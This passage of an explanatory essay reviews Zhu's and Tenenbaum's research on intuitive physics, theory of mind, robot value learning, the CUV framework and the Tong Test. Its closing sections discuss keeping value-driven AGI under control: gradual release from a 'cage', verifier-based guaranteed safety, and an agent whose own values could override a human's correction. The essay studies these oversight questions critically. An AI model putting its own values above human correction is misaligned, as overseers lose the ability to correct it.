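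Lu and Zhu also tested the simulation theory of intuitive physics on materials that are harder to simulate than blocks. *Probabilistic Simulation Predicts Human Performance on Viscous Fluid-Pouring Problem* (2016) reports that people use a liquid's apparent thickness and volume to judge how it will pour. *Consistent Probabilistic Simulation Underlying Human Judgment in Substance Dynamics* extends this work to sand and rigid balls, and again finds judgments consistent with a noisy simulation. However, *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) argues that simulation does not explain everything and adds heuristics to the theory.

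Researchers had mostly studied physical and social perception separately. In *Partitioning the Perception of Physical and Social Events* (2019), Shu, Peng, Lu and Zhu put them in one framework. They built on a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers see a few moving shapes as characters with goals and relationships.

The researchers generated 850 clips of a red and a green dot moving in and around a box with a gap for a door. Each clip lasted 1 to 1.5 seconds. Some dots were objects that bounced around or were joined by an invisible rod, spring or rope. Others were agents that pushed themselves along, either to leave the box or to stop the other dot from leaving. Thirty students each watched half of the clips, imagining they were security footage, and judged whether the dots were two people, two objects or one of each.

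The model gives every dot two scores:

- Violation of physics = the average over time of |v − v̂|², where v is the dot's actual velocity and v̂ is the velocity that a neural network predicts for an ordinary object. The network had learned from clips of colliding objects.
- Intention = the average over time of cos α for the goal that fits best, where α is the angle between the dot's motion and the direction of the goal. A dot that heads straight for its goal scores 1, and negative averages count as 0.

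The intention score is a much simplified form of inverse planning, because it depends only on the direction of movement and doesn't require computing a route.

Clips that people saw as two humans mostly scored high on both measures, and clips they saw as two objects scored low on both. Clips with one human and one object fell in between. A classifier that used only these two scores predicted the average human response with a correlation of 0.748. The correlation between different people's responses was 0.728, so the classifier's predictions matched people's responses about as well as those responses matched one another.

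People sometimes misjudged what they saw. They were less likely to see two humans when the agents pushed themselves less often. Objects joined by an invisible rod or spring looked more human than colliding objects, because the joined objects moved in ways that no visible force could explain.

In a second experiment, 25 students watched 216 clips in which many people had seen one dot as a human and the other as an object, and said which dot was which. In the clips where the students agreed most, the two dots violated physics to a similar degree, but the "human" dot showed much clearer intention. People seem to use strange movement to tell that something social is happening, and movement towards a goal to tell who is responsible for it.

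The good fit partly reflects how the researchers made the clips, since the intention score considers only the two goals that the simulated agents had. Real scenes have many more possible goals, and an observer doesn't get a list of them. The fit also doesn't prove that the brain uses one system for both kinds of event. Torabian, Pyles and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Representations that Reveal a Unified Continuum between Physical and Social Events*, note that earlier evidence links physical and social reasoning to separate brain regions. The two scores could describe people's judgments well even if different regions compute them.

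### What do two people believe in common?

Zhu's work with Tao Gao went further into theory of mind. In *Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos*, Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2021) tried to infer from video what two people each believe and which beliefs they share. In one clip, a man puts a teddy bear on a desk and leaves, and a second man hides it in a bag. When the first man comes back and can't find it, the second spreads his hands as if he knew nothing.

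To follow such a scene, the program keeps track of "five minds":

- what each person believes (two minds)
- what each person thinks the other believes (two minds)
- what they both know that they share (the "common mind").

Each mind is a list of objects and their properties, such as location. At any moment an object can appear in a mind, disappear from it, change or stay the same. The common mind is meant to avoid an endless regress, in which A thinks that B thinks that A thinks, and so on. People seldom reason more than one or two levels deep, and the authors propose that they rely on common ground instead.

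The program starts with body posture, gaze and the positions of objects. It divides the video into episodes and classifies each as no communication, attention following (one person looks where the other is looking) or joint attention (both look at something and know that they are doing so). It then looks for the most probable changes in the five minds. For example, if both people look at a cup together, the cup's position can enter the common mind. If only one of them sees it move, the other has a false belief about where it is.

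Fan and colleagues recorded 88 videos, about 73 minutes in total, with 12 people in seven scenarios. One person in each pair wore eye-tracking glasses. Forty videos contained a false belief about an object, and 13 contained a false belief about what the other person believed. Volunteers labelled the beliefs, and an expert checked the labels. The researchers trained the program on 62 videos and tested it on the other 26.

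Fan and colleagues' program had an average F1 score of 0.375 on the test videos, while the best conventional neural network scored 0.244. F1 combines how many changes a program finds with how often it is right, and a perfect score is 1. Nothing changes in more than 99% of cases, and a program that always answered "no change" would score about 0.25, so the conventional networks had learned almost nothing useful. Fan and colleagues' program clearly did better but was still far from reliable. Its lowest score of the five, 0.299, was for the common mind, the most original part of the theory.

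The researchers also used the predicted belief changes to summarize videos by picking out their key moments. Thirty-three people compared these summaries with those from three existing methods and significantly preferred the new ones. This is encouraging, though a summary can be good even if some of the predicted beliefs are wrong.

Unlike the 2009 maze model, this program represents false beliefs explicitly. But it doesn't represent what people want, so it could detect that the first man is wrong about the teddy bear but not explain why the second man hid it. The correct answers came from the volunteers' interpretations, not from the people in the videos.

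### Robots that learn a user's priorities

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) examines how robots can learn what matters to a user while they work together. Lu and Zhu are co-authors, but the Gao here is Xiaofeng Gao, not Tao Gao. "Bidirectional" means that the robots should learn the user's priorities and the user should learn the robots' current estimate of them.

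In their game, a human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts have to reach the far corner, and on the way they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Only the commander sees how important each goal is, as percentages that add up to 100. The scouts start by giving each goal 25%.

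In each round every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts assume that the commander is more likely to accept a route that serves the important goals:

P(accept) = exp(β θ·f) / [exp(β θ·f) + exp(β θ·f′)]

Here θ is the set of weights on the four goals, f is the expected outcome of plans that include the route, f′ is the outcome of plans without it, and β sets how consistently the commander chooses.

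In an invented example with β = 1, a route would add 2 points for investigating devices and lose 1 point for time. A commander who gives 70% of the weight to devices and 10% to time gains 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.3 and accepts with a probability of about 0.79. With the two weights swapped, the gain is −0.5 and the probability is about 0.38. Acceptance therefore gives the scouts evidence of about two to one that devices matter more to the commander. The scouts keep a single best estimate of the commander's weights, rather than a probability for every possible set, and shift it in the direction that makes the commander's actual answers more probable.

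The scouts also assume the commander is trying to teach them. The commander can answer three proposals in eight ways, and a helpful teacher would choose the one that moves the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. So the scouts compare the answers they received with those the commander could have given, and adjust their estimate again.

To test the effect of explanations, the researchers randomly divided students into three groups. One saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a short reason, for instance that the route was among the best for saving time. The third saw a full explanation with the costs of each route and the changes in the scouts' estimated priorities. The researchers excluded 19 students who failed attention checks and 13 whose results were outliers, which left 135 students, 45 per group.

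| | Routes only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true one | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Did users get better at estimating the scouts' priorities? | No | Yes | Yes, and most accurately |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

*Results from Yuan and colleagues. Agreement is Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.*

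Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.5 means that the scouts put three quarters of all pairs of goals in the right order. They reached roughly their final accuracy a quarter of the way through the game. The scouts used the same learning method in every group, so the explanations must have worked by helping users understand what a route was for and give more useful answers.

Full explanations gave the scouts no significant advantage over brief ones. They did help users understand the scouts, but made play about ten minutes longer. Trust did not differ between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination and could hardly make a disastrous mistake.

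The game randomly assigned each student one of seven sets of values, which the designers had written as percentages, instead of using the student's own. Four sets had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one valued everything except resources. This gave Yuan and colleagues a correct answer to measure against, which they would not have had with people's real values. But real priorities can be vague or change along the way, and they may involve goals that nobody has listed. The study also didn't test whether better alignment improved performance in the game, which the researchers leave for later work.

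Zilong Zheng, one of the co-authors, has since worked on household robots at BIGAI, without Lu or Song-Chun Zhu. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of everyday chores in which a robot has to learn a person's preferences and apply them to new situations within physical limits.

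## Where do Zhu's views on values and cognitive architecture differ?

Zhu and Tenenbaum's joint 2020 paper treats preferences as something to explain. Zhu and colleagues define utility as a function U that an observer constructs by watching what someone chooses. The function ranks the options, with U(a) > U(b) when the person prefers a to b. The person need not calculate anything, or even know what they are after. Zhu and colleagues call this a positive theory, meaning that it describes how people behave and leaves open how they should.

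One of their examples is a program that analyzed how people chose chairs in offices and meeting rooms. People considered comfort, the effort of reaching a chair, and their social goals. From their choices, the program learned which forces on each part of the body feel comfortable. The program uses these utilities to explain people's choices and has no such preferences of its own.

In the text of a July 2026 speech, *朱松纯两万字演讲*, Zhu (2026) describes intelligence as subjective and internal in origin, with an inner value system that drives it to explore and create. On this view, a machine needs its own values to decide what to do.

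Part of the change is only in vocabulary. The 2020 paper uses "value" for a measurable quantity such as a price, and "utility" for how much someone wants something. Zhu's later papers use "value" for hunger, comfort and responsibility, which would fit the 2020 paper's definition of utility. The 2020 paper already describes utility as an invisible force behind behaviour, but the later papers also make that force a principle for designing machines.

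This contrast comes from comparing their texts. Zhu doesn't seem to present it as a disagreement with Tenenbaum, whose work he still cites in support of his own.

### An agent that sets its own tasks

Zhu's framework for such a machine is called CUV. Di He, Cong Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework*, with Zhu as the last author, describe any agent by three components:

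- **C, the cognitive architecture:** the modules of the agent's mind and the connections between them, including theory of mind.
- **U, the potential functions:** the agent's skills, such as recognising objects or planning a movement.
- **V, the value functions:** its urges, preferences and social attachments, and what benefits it or its group.

U stands for skills here, not utility. Utility in the 2020 paper's sense is closer to V.

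The architecture connects skills and values in four steps. In the formulas, *x* is the scene, and each θ is a set of adjustable settings.

1. It selects the values that matter now: V_select(V; θ_agent). The agent's profile, θ_agent, covers both innate preferences and learned social norms.
2. It selects skills that could serve those values: U_select(U, V_select, x; θ_U).
3. It describes the scene as a parse graph, the structure from Zhu's image grammar: PG_Gen(x, U_select; θ_PG).
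4. It imagines a future parse graph in which the selected values would be higher: PG_PlanGen(x, U_select, V_select; θ_plan).

The task is the path from the current graph to the future one. The agent can carry it out with an ordinary method such as reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, a hungry agent in a kitchen might cook a meal or heat one in the microwave.

The paper doesn't specify a rule for weighing one value against another. In an invented example, an agent multiplies the importance of each value by how unsatisfied it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent has recently eaten, there is a cup at the edge of the table, and there are crumbs on the floor.

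- Food: 3 × 0.1 = 0.3
- Safety: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6
- Tidiness: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

Safety comes first, so the agent selects vision and grasping, imagines the cup in the middle of the table, and moves it there. A few hours later, the unmet need for food has risen to 0.9, which gives it a score of 2.7, and the agent goes to look for a snack. It does both without being told to, but somebody chose the weights 3, 2 and 1. If tidiness had a weight of 4, the agent would have started with the crumbs instead of moving the cup.

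Di He and colleagues expect values to grow in stages. An agent begins with its own needs, such as food and safety, then comes to care about relations with others, such as reputation and responsibility, and finally about a whole community. It can pick up new values from experienced agents, as children do from parents, or develop them by itself. Learning by example is already familiar in AI, but Di He and colleagues explain much less about how an agent would come to care about something nobody had shown it.

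The authors also ask when an agent stops developing. A monkey may stop because its brain or body limits its skills, or because it sees no point in learning anything beyond what it needs to eat and reproduce. To treat such cases mathematically, they write the whole agent as a system that changes over time:

d(C, U, V)/dt = Evo(C, U, V, t)

In the simplest case, Evo multiplies the agent's current state by a fixed symmetric matrix, and the system converges to zero if all the eigenvalues are negative. Read literally, this describes an agent that ends up with no skills and no values. In another case, the agent moves downhill on an "energy" function F and, under certain conditions, settles at a minimum. These are general facts about differential equations. They could become informative about minds if somebody specified Evo or F for a real agent, but until then they can't be used to predict which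 values it will end up with.

### Can a test show what an agent values?

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024; online 2023) proposes a way to measure both skills and values. Yujia Peng had earlier worked with Lu and Zhu on the experiments with moving dots. "Tong" is the Chinese character for "general", as in artificial general intelligence (AGI). The test takes place in a simulated 3D world with objects, rules of physics and other agents, some controlled by people.

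A task consists of a set of starting states and a set of end states, such as any scene with an empty cup and any scene with the same cup full. The platform is meant to generate an unlimited number of tasks by combining objects, states and actions. It creates new scenes each time so that an agent can't pass by memorising old ones.

The test has five dimensions for ability (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) and one for values. Each has five levels. Cleaning a table might require level 2 in vision, level 3 in movement, level 3 in reasoning and level 2 in values. An agent's score on each dimension is the highest level at which it succeeds, so the result is six numbers.

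To test an agent's values, the researchers give it no goal. They might put a cup at the edge of a table and see whether the agent moves it to safety. Other examples in the paper are a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill that has fallen on the floor next to spilled coffee, and a small child who asks for sharp scissors. Peng and colleagues argue that an agent needs values to guide it because no set of rules or training examples can cover every such case.

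The scissors example shows that strict obedience can be dangerous, but it's less clear that the agent needs values of its own. A household robot with a good model of what parents want and a general instruction to look after a family would also refuse to hand over the scissors. It would only need to understand other people's values and have a reason to act on them, which is a weaker requirement than Zhu's.

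The test also faces the problem that inverse planning is meant to solve. An agent that moves the cup may care about safety, prefer objects in the middle of tables, or have learned that people reward this action. An observer would have to vary the scene, for example with a plastic cup or an empty house, and infer the value that best explains all the choices. So even if V is a real component inside the machine, testers have to construct a utility function from the outside, as in the 2020 paper.

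The five levels run from survival to the good of the group, and Peng and colleagues base them on Maslow's hierarchy of needs and similar theories from psychology. But an agent at the top level is not necessarily safer than one at the bottom, since people have done a great deal of harm for the good of a group.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on general intelligence, told Mindplex in *This test is useful* that he considers such tests useful tools but not definitive measurements. He points out that general intelligence, unlike temperature or pressure, has no precise definition.

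BIGAI's main demonstration is Tong Tong, a virtual girl that the institute presented in 2024, according to a profile of Zhu in World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026). ICLR's abstract for a talk by Zhu, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, states that the Tong Test rates her intelligence as equal to a three- or four-year-old child's. BIGAI both built the agent and designed the test, so a result from an outside laboratory would be stronger evidence.

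### The speech of July 2026

On 19 July 2026, Zhu spoke about AGI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Song Yajuan (2026) reports in *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯*, written for the Chinese news site Guangming, that Zhu wants research to move from "task-driven" to "value-driven" AI. A task-driven system works on goals that people set for it. Zhu complains that language models have no motive of their own and can never answer the question "why should I do this?"

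Zhu's second complaint is that language models don't truly understand anything. In the published text, he calls them statistical tools for matching patterns, without real reasoning or a grasp of causes, and says that equating them with general intelligence is a sleight of hand. He also rejects the idea that more data and computing power will eventually produce general intelligence. He has held this view for years. In a January 2025 interview by Yuan Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, he urged China to try several routes at once, including models of human cognition and learning from small data.

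The second complaint is weaker than the first. Knowing that a model learned by predicting text is not enough to tell what it can now do, and Zhu's own group in Beijing has found that some language models discover the causal structure of a room of levers in fewer attempts than untrained students. This evidence does not refute the point about motives, because an excellent problem-solver may still depend on others for its problems. That may not be a defect, since many people would rather have a capable machine that waits for instructions.

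Zhu links his programme to the Chinese idea of *xin*, which means both heart and mind. His slogan, "establish a *xin* for machines", echoes a line by the eleventh-century philosopher Zhang Zai. The article *为人文赋理*, whose title is the other half of the slogan, links an AI's value system to *liangzhi*, the innate moral knowledge in Wang Yangming's philosophy, and its cognitive architecture to the *xin* of Chan Buddhism.

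Song reports that Zhu presented this tradition in the speech as an alternative to Western reductionism. The idea may well have shaped what he wants to build, but it does not supply the missing details. People are born with *liangzhi*, according to Wang, but an engineer has to decide what goes into V. The Tong Test takes its levels of value largely from Western psychology.

Song also reports that Tong Tong, now in its third generation, came first overall in an "authoritative evaluation" and beat GPT-5 and other foreign models on six tasks. Song does not name the evaluator or the tasks and gives no scores. OpenAI had released newer models than GPT-5 by then.

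Such comparisons can depend heavily on the setup. *TongSIM* (2025), for example, describes a simulated home with eight types of household task, from counting objects to packing luggage. The researchers gave general-purpose models images and lists of objects and prompted them to act, without extra training. Nothing connects this test to the six tasks, but if the six tasks were evaluated similarly, it would matter a great deal whether Tong Tong had practised in the same simulator.

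### How Tenenbaum's group models morality and language

Tenenbaum's models contain agents that act on utilities too. The walkers in inverse planning, for example, choose their routes according to costs and goals. His group has also studied how a learner acquires moral preferences.

Zhu and colleagues refer to this research in 2020 as a combination of utility calculus and Bayesian inference. The main paper is *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (2017) by Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Tenenbaum. In their model, a person's utility includes other people's welfare, with a weight for each person:

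Utility of a choice = Σ weight of person *j* × effect on the welfare of *j*

A child can infer the weights from what others do. In an invented example, an uncle can help either one cousin or two strangers. If he gives a cousin three times the weight of a stranger, he will probably help the cousin (3 against 2). If he weights everyone equally, he will probably help the strangers (2 against 1). He helps the strangers. If the two weightings were equally likely beforehand, and predict this choice with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the probability that he weights everyone equally is now 0.8. The child can use this to predict how the uncle will treat people he has never met.

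Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors also have to explain why the child would adopt the uncle's weights instead of just predicting them. They give the learner "meta-values", which determine whose values it should move towards and how far its moral theory should fit its own attachments. So Tenenbaum's group also builds something like a value system into the learner, but it is much smaller than V and mainly guides learning from other people.

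On language models, Zhu and Tenenbaum differ mostly about the role the models should play. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), Lionel Wong, Gabriel Grand, Tenenbaum and others use a language model to translate sentences into a probabilistic program, which does the reasoning. In one example, a tug-of-war tournament, the program gives every player a hidden strength and a chance of being lazy in any match. The language model turns a sentence about who won into a condition on the program, and a question about who is strong into a query. Bayesian inference then computes the answer. The group's 2025 work on statements about belief is similar: a language model translates the statements, and a Bayesian theory-of-mind model evaluates them.

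CUV allows the same division of labour. The hungry agent in the kitchen uses a language skill to read a recipe, so a language model could be one of the skills in U. Zhu and Tenenbaum could agree that a language model works best as part of a larger system. They disagree more about what the rest of the system should contain.

### Graphs, programs and the shape of a mind

Zhu's larger system grew out of the And-Or graph, and Tenenbaum's models use probabilistic programs. Any And-Or graph can be written as a probabilistic program, in which an And-node is a function that calls each of its parts and an Or-node is a random choice. A program for the clock grammar would pick two or three hands, pick a style of numbers, add a frame, and check that the parts fit together.

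Programs are more general than grammars. They can do arithmetic, remember earlier results, or run a physics engine, all of which would be awkward to express as parts and alternatives. But inference in an arbitrary program can be extremely slow, while the regular structure of a grammar often allows efficient search. The 2016 method for inferring people's plans from video used both, since its graph of plans was part of what Zhu and colleagues describe as a probabilistic programming framework.

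The bigger difference is in scope. Di He and colleagues want a single architecture for the whole agent, in the tradition of Soar and ACT-R, two earlier attempts to model the mind as one system. They criticise these for handling only specific, simple tasks. Tenenbaum's group usually writes a separate model for each ability and tests it against people's judgments. This makes the models easier to refute but does not explain how a mind decides which of them to use. Zhu's value selector is an answer to that question, though it has not yet been tested quantitatively in the way the tower and maze models have.

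### Who chooses the values, and who can correct them?

At a panel discussion in 2023, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, asked Zhu how people could keep AGI agents in check. According to BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), a feature that the institute supported, Zhu proposed relaxing the limits on an agent's abilities and values step by step, much as engineers first keep a robot in a cage and slowly give it more freedom. He added that people can control an agent better if its architecture is explicit and they understand how it works.

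A gradual approach is sensible, but an agent that behaves well in a cage may meet new situations outside it. The hope for transparency is also in tension with the CUV paper, which suggests using neural networks to produce both the current and future parse graphs. People could then read the graphs without knowing why the network chose them.

Tenenbaum and Russell are both among the authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, which seeks safety by a different route. It requires three things:

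- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For a robot cook, the specification might limit the chance that hot oil reaches a person to one in a million per meal. The verifier would have to show that the robot's controller stays below that limit in every situation the world model covers. A probabilistic program is a natural way to write such a model, because people can inspect it and a computer can reason with it. But if the model leaves out the family dog, the proof doesn't cover what happens when the dog runs under the robot's feet. Harms such as manipulating people are also much harder to specify than burns.

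This proposal doesn't depend on the AI having good values of its own. Zhu places more hope in values, and the abstract of his ICLR talk presents morality that emerges from the CUV framework as a solution to AGI safety. He has also dismissed much of the talk about human extinction as marketing by AI companies, though he agrees that safety and regulation matter. Companies can profit from such talk, but most of the people who signed the 2024 paper are academics.

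The two positions are closer than that suggests. Peng and colleagues want systems independent of the value-driven AGI to constrain its tasks and behaviour. They don't describe how these systems would work, and one of them could be a verifier of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

Both approaches need someone to decide what counts as good or acceptable. Peng and colleagues would let designers define some values in advance, such as a high priority for human safety, and refine others through human feedback. They want the result to reflect human society rather than particular individuals or organisations. But as Zhu and colleagues noted in 2020, one society may regard favouring relatives as corrupt while another sees it as a duty. The CUV framework can represent both views as different agent profiles, but it has no procedure for choosing between them.

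Di He and colleagues chose democracy, civilization and the rule of law to illustrate the highest level of values. All three are on the Chinese government's list of core socialist values. Researchers elsewhere might have chosen privacy or individual rights.

The agent would also find it hard to notice its own mistakes. If it gives tidiness too much weight, it counts a spotless floor as a success, and its own values confirm the error. Somebody else has to point out the mistake, and the agent has to accept the correction. Russell has long argued that a machine should remain uncertain about what people want, because it then has a reason to treat an objection as information. The robot scouts in Zhu's 2022 experiment came fairly close to this, even though they kept only a single best guess of the commander's priorities. They had no priorities of their own, and they treated a rejected route as evidence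 about the commander's. In a CUV agent, the same rejection would compete with the agent's existing values unless its designers gave the human's answer precedence.
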